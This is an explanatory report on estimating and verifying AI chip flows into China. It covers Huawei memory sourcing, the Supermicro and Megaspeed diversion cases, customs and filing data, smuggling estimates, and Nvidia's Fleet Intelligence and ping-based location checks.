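It doesn't show who sold the memory to Huawei, or when. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and the 910C went into mass shipment in 2025. Unless the SK Hynix stacks were about five years old, they came through other buyers. The type of memory also can't distinguish legal purchases from later smuggling, because HBM2E allegedly continued to reach China after the controls took effect.

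The US rules banned exports of HBM on its own but allowed chips that contained it if the processor was weak enough. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) alleges that a distributor supplied Samsung memory to a chip design company, which had it packaged with a cheap processor and shipped to China, where buyers removed the memory. The main public clue was the distributor's revenue, which rose sharply after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues wrote later in 2025 that the revenue had returned to normal and that they believed this route had closed, though others might exist.

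The technique was in use again, or still in use, by November 2026. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes it, based on interviews with smugglers, Huawei customers and others familiar with the company's supply chain. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) summarises the findings. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach the memory to processors too weak for data center use, and the packages travel to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with export rules.

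This is weaker evidence than a seizure or court record. Stan quotes TechRadar's criticism that the account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The Information itself says the full extent of the smuggling is unclear.

Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled memory by treating two distributors' revenue above its usual level as income from smuggling. It converts that income to memory at $15 per gigabyte, assigns 80 percent to Huawei, and calls the result highly speculative. Revenue can rise for reasons other than smuggling, and the method misses smuggling by anyone other than the two distributors.

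The price of memory is also uncertain. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E had gone from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. If a unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, the new price is about $167 per gigabyte, eleven times the figure Epoch AI used. At that price, the revenue that Epoch AI converts into memory for 80,000 chips would buy enough for only about 7,000. The distributors may have charged much less, so the true number could be anywhere between 7,000 and 80,000.

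Customs statistics have similar weaknesses. Memory inside a package declared as a processor doesn't appear among memory exports. Even for openly declared memory, the value of trade is a poor guide to quantity. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) found that rising prices pushed the value of world memory exports to a record in April 2026, while shipment volumes stayed largely flat.

### How visible packaging plants are

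Every finished Ascend must pass through a packaging line, so an observer who could watch those lines could count the processors without estimating dies, memory or yield. The published estimates don't use such counts. Epoch AI's model has no observed figure for packaging output, only the assumption that 80 percent of packages succeed.

Outsiders may be unable to watch the lines from a distance, partly because the operation is small. If each chip with HBM needs an interposer about 50 millimetres square, a standard wafer holds about 20. The 750,000 such chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would then require around 4,000 interposer wafers a month, allowing for failures. SMIC's advanced fabs alone process more than ten times as many wafers. The work might fit in a few halls of an existing factory.

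Those halls would also be hard to tell apart from neighbouring halls that package ordinary chips. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian package ordinary chips in large numbers, and a line for AI chips can share a building, power supply and loading dock with lines for phone or car chips. It doesn't need the cooling equipment that makes a large AI data center recognizable. As with fabs, satellite images and electricity data could show that a site was growing or busy, but not which chips it was packaging.

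Equipment purchases are slightly more informative. Epoch AI lists eight steps in stacking and bonding dies, and the tools for five of them fall outside export controls, so buying them leaves no licensing record. Some sellers publish useful accounts. Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond dies without solder, reports its Chinese revenue every quarter, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. EV Group, which makes a related class of machine, is private and publishes nothing comparable.

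Besi's figures are weak evidence of current Ascend production, because HBM stacks normally use solder connections and Huawei doesn't plan to stack logic dies in an Ascend until 2030. Buyers of Besi's machines may want them for phone processors or storage chips.

The number of machines is also only a rough guide to capacity. Patel and colleagues note that stacking firms can use older bonding machines at lower speed without much effect on cost. Import data also exclude Chinese-made tools, as they do for fabs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* names three Chinese companies developing tools to assemble HBM.

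### Counting with access to the plants

Packaging plants would be among the best places to count processors if inspectors had access to them. Inspectors could compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. Each 910C should use up two compute dies and eight memory stacks, so anyone who falsified one record would have to falsify the others to match.

They would need to track the failed packages as well. If Huawei packages 430,000 working 910Cs at a yield of 80 percent, it also produces about 107,000 failed ones, which contain 860,000 memory stacks. The smugglers' workshops recover memory from finished packages, although many stacks crack or warp. If every stack survived, there would be enough memory for another 86,000 working chips.

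A count at declared plants would miss chips finished at an undeclared plant. For chips that use foreign memory, records from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could help close this gap. If each company reported every memory stack it sold and the buyer, and each buyer had to account for the finished chips, inspectors could look for stacks that were missing from those accounts. The smuggling cases suggest that records should cover the memory even after someone attaches it to a weak processor, since that is the point at which it escaped the export rules.

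Korean and American records would cover a shrinking share of Huawei's HBM supply if Chinese production grows as expected. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, twenty times as many as at the end of 2025. Inspectors would then need access to CXMT, XMC and the firms that stack their wafers, and those records would no longer give an upper limit on the number of Ascends.

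## Trade records, filings and the smuggling of Nvidia servers

Nvidia, unlike Huawei, is a listed company that reports its revenue every quarter, so outsiders know roughly how many AI chips it sells. They know much less about where the chips go. US rules require a licence to export the most advanced ones to China, but buyers there have obtained them anyway. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research organisation at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, but treats the exact volume as unknown.

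### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send Nvidia-equipped servers to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a contractor and broker. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, so most of the account below remains an allegation. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

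*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had executives of a company in Southeast Asia ("Company-1" in the charges) order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of these in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked the servers and sent them to China.

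These transactions left many records, which the table compares with the allegations. The row on leases comes from *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

| Record | What it showed | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's sales to Company-1 | About $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 | The sales took place |
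| End-user documents | Company-1 would use the servers | The users were in China |
| Data center leases | Company-1 had room for the servers | The leases were false |
| Warehouse audit | The servers were in storage | The machines on display were replicas |
| US export licences for China | Nothing | Nobody involved had a licence |

The sales record was accurate, but it showed only who had paid for the servers. Every record about their location or use was false or missing.

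The release gives the value of the servers but not their number. It alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, but doesn't give a total for China over the whole period. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips, half of them Nvidia B200s, with a combined capacity equal to 141,000 H100s. Since the indictment states that most of the servers went to China, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did. At the same average price of about $31,000 per chip, the $510 million worth of servers would contain roughly 16,000 chips.

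An outsider could have noticed that Company-1 had nowhere to use so many chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a Bloomberg report that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm. He calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has a few hundred. Epoch AI's power figures for installed chips give about 140 megawatts. A data center of that size needs a grid connection and usually building permits, so it would have been easier to confirm that OBON had no such data center than to find the servers.

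Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's purchases grew, and they stopped shipments and ordered audits, according to the summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and arranged for a friendly auditor. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that sellers had moved $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes the newspaper's evidence as sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge. Epoch AI points out that the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's products, though these may not have been the same servers as those in the indictment.

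The Justice Department didn't say in its release what started the investigation. The evidence it described includes encrypted messages, false documents and surveillance footage, which outsiders could not have obtained from public records. Reuters reported that, according to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges.

Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working copies of the servers for inspection, including at a warehouse that Supermicro audited in August 2025, and used some of them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the December inspection, cameras recorded Sun and another broker putting labels and serial-number stickers on the copies. An inspector who only compared the stickers with a list might have found no discrepancy. It would have been harder to deceive an inspector who opened a random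 sample of the machines, switched them on, or required the chips to identify themselves electronically, as location checks do.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors extended the case to Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces the charges and alleges that the group also diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Supermicro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw allegedly responded by having a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers. If so, the hold blocked only orders placed in Megaspeed's own name.

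### What customs records contain

A customs declaration normally gives a product code, a value, a quantity or weight, the country of origin and the declared destination. Nearly all countries take the first six digits of the code from the same international system. Servers usually fall under 8471.50, the code for computer processing units, whether they contain eight AI chips or none. Chip modules shipped separately often fall under codes for computer parts, which also cover many ordinary circuit boards.

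The value is more informative than the code. At the average price in the Supermicro case, a server with eight chips would cost about $250,000, many times the price of an ordinary server. But published statistics usually add up a month's shipments under each code, so a few AI servers and many cheap ones can produce the same total. The declared destination may also be only an intermediate stop. Customs officers don't normally follow goods after import, so their records don't show who later buys a server, who rents it or what it computes.

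Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Malaysia was building data centers at the time, but buyers may also have hurried to import chips before a new US rule took effect, and smugglers may have been using the country as a transit point. The monthly totals are consistent with any mixture of these explanations.

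Comparing two countries' records of the same trade gives stronger evidence. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Juniewicz describes the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The caution is warranted because Malaysia might have recorded some of the same goods as exports to Hong Kong or Singapore, or left them out as goods in transit, and some of the servers may have had no AI chips.

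Smuggled chips can appear in China's import statistics because importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. Selling the chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI notes. The comparison works because only one of the two countries receives a false declaration. It would be much less reliable for checking an agreement in which China had promised to limit its imports, because China would then have a reason to falsify its figures.

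Records of individual shipments can name the importer and describe the goods. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. The imports show that the cut-off failed to stop the supply, but they don't prove that Nvidia sold to Megaspeed after the cut-off, since server makers and brokers also sell Nvidia hardware.

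Such records are incomplete, however. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used six months of government records and trade data to trace diverted chips. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and says that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume". In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a database that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI hardware imports. Customs records are better suited to this purpose, because an error about one shipment hardly affects a national total, but they cannot show whether a particular importer still has the chips.

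### What company filings leave out

Nvidia's filings have also listed revenue by country, but these figures don't show where the chips ended up. In its annual report for the fiscal year ending in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its $130.5 billion revenue to Singapore, based on customers' billing locations. It said that customers centralise their invoices there and that shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent of revenue. More than $20 billion of products billed to Singapore therefore went elsewhere.

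Even an accurate shipping address might not have revealed the alleged Supermicro diversion. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, and its accounts record those sales. The server makers' customers, and anyone they resell to, appear only in other companies' records, if at all.

Filings are much better evidence of the total number of chips sold. Epoch AI's sales database covers the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI bases its figures on reported revenue and estimated prices. It also draws on company announcements, analysts and press reports, and gives 90 percent intervals where it can. Nvidia has disclosed the most about its sales, including totals for its recent Hopper and Blackwell generations.

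The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, shows how an error in price affects estimates of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch AI's data and counts 1,495,352 chips, which implies an average price of about $12,000. If the true average price was 10 percent higher, the count would fall by about 136,000. Because an H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's peak performance, the estimate of China's computing capacity would fall by only about 20,000 H100-equivalents.

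ChinaTalk adds up four sources of computing power available to China. Its ranges show how much difference filings make.

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Highest ÷ lowest | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.4 | Filings of listed sellers |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 2 | Company reports and analysts' estimates |
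| Data centers abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 3 | Tender documents and press reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 7 | Indictments and press reports |

The range for Chinese chips is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk considers this figure relatively reliable because it can be worked out from company reports, but Huawei's Ascend chips make up 78 percent of it. Huawei isn't publicly listed, so that part depends on the disputed estimates of its production. ChinaTalk couldn't find specifications or order numbers for two smaller chip designers, Tsingmicro and Sunrise. It expects prospectuses from Chinese chip companies that plan to go public to help in future.

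The buyers are often just as hard to study. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's largest users of AI chips, is privately owned, and Company-1 and Megaspeed are not listed either. Listed companies may also withhold information about their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing capacity serves firms based in China, and none would say.

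Lenders' records can sometimes fill part of the gap. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. In the filings, the servers' owner is a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an internet alcohol retailer. Moonshot contests this account. If the filings are right, a search limited to technology companies would have missed both the owner and the seller.

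Epoch AI's second database, *Data on AI Chip Owners*, estimates which companies own the chips, but not who uses them. Its "Other" category holds chips that Epoch AI hasn't assigned to a named owner. Any hidden stock of Nvidia chips would be in that category, but so are many mistakes about known owners. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other" properly, which had inflated the category, and the world total, by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. The error was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China.

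### How many chips smugglers have moved into China

Published estimates of the total differ more in the width of their ranges than in their medians. The table includes the two components of Epoch AI's estimate.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips | Simulation drawing on reports about sellers |
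| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS figure for 2024 plus a simulation for 2025 |
| Epoch AI, diversion | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million | Known cases, adjusted for undetected ones |
| Epoch AI, resale | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million | Sellers in China × chips per seller |
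| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Weighted blend of its two estimates |

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts from a list of alleged cases. The smallest involves six chips and a college student. The Supermicro case accounts for half of the total of 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed for another 39 percent. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has been detected:

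*smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of the allegations that is true ÷ share of smuggling detected*

The detection rate matters most in this calculation, and uncertainty about it can account for almost the whole range of estimates. As a rough check, if three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, the total would be about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or about 150,000 after Epoch AI's general deduction of 20 percent for inaccurate reporting. Dividing that by Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 percent gives about 600,000, close to the 530,000 from its simulation. A detection rate of 10 percent would give 1.5 million, and one of 80 percent would give 190,000.

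Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. It reasons that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. It gives the upper limit of its estimate as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

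The formula also makes the estimate sensitive to new cases. With the median inputs, each chip in a newly discovered case adds about three to the total. But a major indictment might equally mean that investigators are catching a larger share of the trade, in which case the estimate should rise by less. ChinaTalk's simulation is similarly sensitive. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the author raised the lower limit in response to the Supermicro charges.

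The resale estimate does not use the detection rate for exporters, but it has other weak inputs. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that China had between 20 and 200 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher limit for the months when the United States had banned the H20. The evidence comes largely from journalists. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25, while the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Some of those shops may have had no chips, and reporters could not have found buyers who arranged their own imports. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers.

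The combined range is narrower than either component's because Epoch AI averages the two simulations. Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the errors are independent, and these may not be. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, and the resale model borrows from the CNAS estimate, as does ChinaTalk's. The lower limit of 290,000 therefore deserves less confidence than the 90 percent interval suggests.

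A smaller problem with ChinaTalk's total is that it counts each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100-equivalent, although CNAS thought about a third were older and much weaker A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to about 103,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce ChinaTalk's total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

Evidence about Megaspeed has changed since Epoch AI published its estimate. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them in an audit the US government had requested. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them. But according to Grunewald, two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia reported visiting said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all the missing chips were in those warehouses, the rough calculation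 above would give about 430,000 instead of about 600,000.

Other reports suggest a higher total. Grunewald repeats a claim by two unnamed people, first published by The Information, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases covers about 157,000 chips in total. It is unclear how many of the 240,000 are already on that list, and an anonymous claim is weaker evidence than an indictment. Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents is enough for 29 to 160 clusters of 10,000 each, and it excludes chips smuggled in 2026.

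## Location checks on Nvidia chips

The defendants in the Supermicro case were allegedly able to use false leases and replica servers because the evidence of the chips' location came from documents and visits. A location check takes its evidence from the chip itself. In a press release on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent GPUs to outside customers) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that it says can verify the identity and location of its products.

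### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence to engineers mainly as a maintenance tool. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads each GPU's power use, temperature, activity and errors, and streams this data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia described the service as optional in December 2025, and Converge Digest (2026) dates its general release to May 2026.

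Because the agent runs on a machine that the operator controls, a dishonest operator could try to falsify its figures. The attestation result is harder to fake. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the agent can obtain measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with credentials held on the device. A separate Nvidia service then compares these measurements with those expected from a genuine, unaltered chip. This check runs daily or on demand and ends in a pass or a fail, and replica servers that didn't work could not have passed it.

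| Information | Where it comes from | Chip generations |
|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature, activity, errors | The agent on the operator's server | Hopper, Blackwell, Vera Rubin |
| Whether the GPU is genuine and unaltered | Measurements that carry the GPU's signature | Blackwell, Vera Rubin |
| Location | Reportedly server data and communication delay | Not announced |

Location is the least documented part of the tool. Nvidia's introduction says operators can view servers grouped by the site where they enrolled them, but it doesn't describe a way to measure a server's location. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses server data and communication delays to track location.

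The reliability of the location check depends heavily on which component answers when Nvidia measures the delay. If the GPU signs the reply, the operator can't easily fake it. If the agent replies on its own, an operator could run the agent in Singapore and forward the attestation requests to a GPU in China. Passing the daily check would then prove that the GPU was genuine, but not that it was in Singapore.

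Attestation also does not cover the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. About half of the 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case were probably Hoppers, judging by Epoch AI's estimate of the chips' combined capacity.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, while Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. Even if all the covered GPUs were the powerful ones in GB200 systems, their combined computing power would equal that of about 253,000 H100s, or roughly 1 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

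*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Reuters described the tool as new technology to stop the diversion of advanced chips. It also reports that Nvidia hasn't specified when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia hasn't said whether BIS will receive any data between audits. If BIS doesn't, it will depend on customers for evidence, and some of them may be smugglers.

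Enforcement may also be difficult because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers rather than to the companies that use them. According to an earlier Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. This requirement puts little pressure on a company that buys through brokers and has no partner status to lose.

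### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

Researchers have worked out in more detail how a location check could resist a dishonest owner. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server measures how long a chip takes to answer:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the result.
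3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature with the matching public key. Since nobody could have predicted the number, a valid signature shows that the holder of the key produced it after the clock started.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways:

*maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2*

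If a chip replies to a landmark server over fibre within 1 millisecond, it is within about 100 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a landmark server in Singapore.

Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because cables don't run straight, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Suppose a chip 100 kilometres away takes 4 milliseconds to sign. Its reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, which proves only that the chip is within 500 kilometres. If the verifier knows that no chip of that model can sign in less than 3.5 milliseconds, it can subtract that time and reduce the limit to 150 kilometres. But if the owner found a way to make the chip sign in 2.5 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 100 kilometres beyond that limit.

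A cautious verifier would allow a similar margin for signal speed by assuming the higher speed of radio in air, nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, a smuggler with a dedicated radio link could answer within 1 millisecond from almost 150 kilometres away. The higher speed would make no practical difference when telling Singapore from Shenzhen, because even a perfect radio link between them would need about 17 milliseconds for the round trip.

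A chip's owner can delay its replies but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A test of whether the chip is near its approved site is therefore much harder to cheat than one that tries to work out where it is. A fast reply to a landmark server beside the approved data center is strong evidence that the chip is there, though a slow reply proves little. If a verifier instead calculates the chip's position from its delays to several landmarks, the owner may be able to shift the result by delaying some of the replies.

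The location check depends on the chip's private key staying secret. A smuggler who copied the key could put it on a cheap computer next to the landmark, which would answer on time while the chip was in China. The chip therefore has to protect the key even from its owner, who may have the chip in a laboratory for years. Relaying the landmark's messages to the distant chip would not work, because the extra travel time would make the answer late.

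### CSET's assessment

CSET published the most thorough assessment of these methods in September 2026, judging them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Jacob Feldgoise, who led the study with two colleagues, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that they had reviewed five groups of methods: in-person visits, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network connections or pings. Only visits and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

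CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News. A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, excluding the time for signing. Pings can therefore distinguish Malaysia from China, but not reliably one data centre from its neighbour. A chip could move from a declared data centre to an undeclared one across town without failing the check.

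The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The ranking therefore holds across a wide range of assumptions, though a simulation can't show how many chips a real system would catch. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". Feldgoise said the added costs might deter some smugglers, but nobody can know how many.

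CSET's preferred design combines pings with visits to investigate suspicious results. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party would know where each chip should be and report any that were elsewhere, even after several changes of owner. CSET suggests letting companies choose their own method during a trial period, after which BIS could make one or more compulsory.

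Fleet Intelligence differs from this design. Nvidia runs the service and has a commercial interest in its customers, and no independent body tracks where every chip should be. The tool may still be useful during a trial period like the one CSET proposes.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which opposes the approach, cites CSET's estimate that the network would need between 39 and 500 landmarks. With 39, many data centers would be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest landmark. That could still be enough to show that a chip in Brazil was not in China, but not to show the same for a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border.

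CSET compared three ways for the chip to sign its replies. Signing in software is the cheapest and least secure, while signing in dedicated hardware is the most secure but excludes chips already in use. As a compromise, CSET recommends a firmware update that would use a protected area inside the chip, though some export-controlled chips don't have one.

R Street Institute argues that a network connection to this protected area would expose confidential data to attack, and that attackers could overload the landmarks or manipulate network delays. The risk to confidential data depends on the design. Fleet Intelligence already uses software on the server to collect signed evidence from the GPU and pass it on, and a timed check could probably use the same route with some extra delay. But the new firmware would be security-critical code on every covered chip, so a mistake in it could affect all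 of them.

CSET concludes that location verification would help by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that "significant shortcomings" limit its net value and have received too little attention.

### The case for location checks and the Chip Security Act

Much of the case for timed checks comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* argued that they are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to enforce export controls. A later paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), includes them among methods that could be ready in about a year. Avellar considers their cost relatively low because chips can already attest to their identity.

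IAPS and CSET recommend similar systems, in which inspectors follow up when routine timed checks raise an alarm. Both accept that smugglers will evade some checks. Avellar argues that a method is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, while CSET puts more weight on what the method would miss.

The usefulness of location checks depends heavily on whether anyone acts on the alarms. Avellar describes BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology, and thinks even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not fully solve these problems. Supermicro's compliance staff already had suspicions, so more leads alone might not have helped. But thousands of chips failing to respond from their declared address would have been harder to explain away than one company's growing orders.

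Supporters of legislation argue that BIS currently can't follow chips after export. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, making this argument. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, also argues that location checks would let the United States approve more exports, because officials would have less need for broad restrictions.

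Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted an exported chip.

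The committee's text also allows periodic on-site audits instead of pings, so the act could become law without leading to any timed checks. Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal experience, objects that the audits need not be random or at short notice, so owners could prepare for them. The replica servers in the Supermicro case support this objection.

The chip industry has questioned whether location tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports on an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested,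 and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about Foster's account. Fleet Intelligence provides better evidence than either statement does that a company can collect reports from chips on a large scale, but it doesn't show that the reports could be trusted if a chip's owner tried to deceive Nvidia.

The act had not become law by early December 2026. Lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected that month. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The same day, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony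 Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In a written statement, Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but said that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

### What a location check cannot show

The simplest way to defeat a location check is to keep the chip from responding to it. According to NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide*, Fleet Intelligence displays the servers an operator has enrolled, so unenrolled servers don't appear. A smuggler could also keep a group of chips off the internet, since the chips can train a model over a local network.

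A chip may fail to respond to a location check because it is being hidden, or because it is in storage, under repair or cut off by a network fault. If a scheme covers 5 million chips and 1 percent of them are unresponsive at any time for innocent reasons, a hidden cluster of 10,000 would raise the number of unresponsive chips only from 50,000 to 60,000. Response rates for each buyer are more informative, since a company that has received 16,000 chips and has none online needs to explain why.

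The chips are most likely in a warehouse, where timed checks are weakest. Avellar notes that these checks give little visibility during shipping and storage. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases both involved warehouses. If half the machines in a warehouse were replicas and inspectors connected ten at random, all ten would be genuine only about once in a thousand inspections.

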